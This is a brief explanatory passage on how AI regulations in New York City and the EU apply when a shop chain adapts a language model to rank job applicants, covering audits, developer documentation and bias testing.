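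Most of the other rules apply to particular uses. Suppose a chain of shops adapts a language model to rank job applicants in New York City and Paris. In New York, the chain needs an independent audit of the ranking tool, but the language model's developer doesn't have to commission one. In Paris, the high-risk duties will apply to the finished tool from December 2027, while the model's developer already has to supply technical information about the model. If that information doesn't include results by race, age or accent, whoever builds the tool will have to test for those differences.
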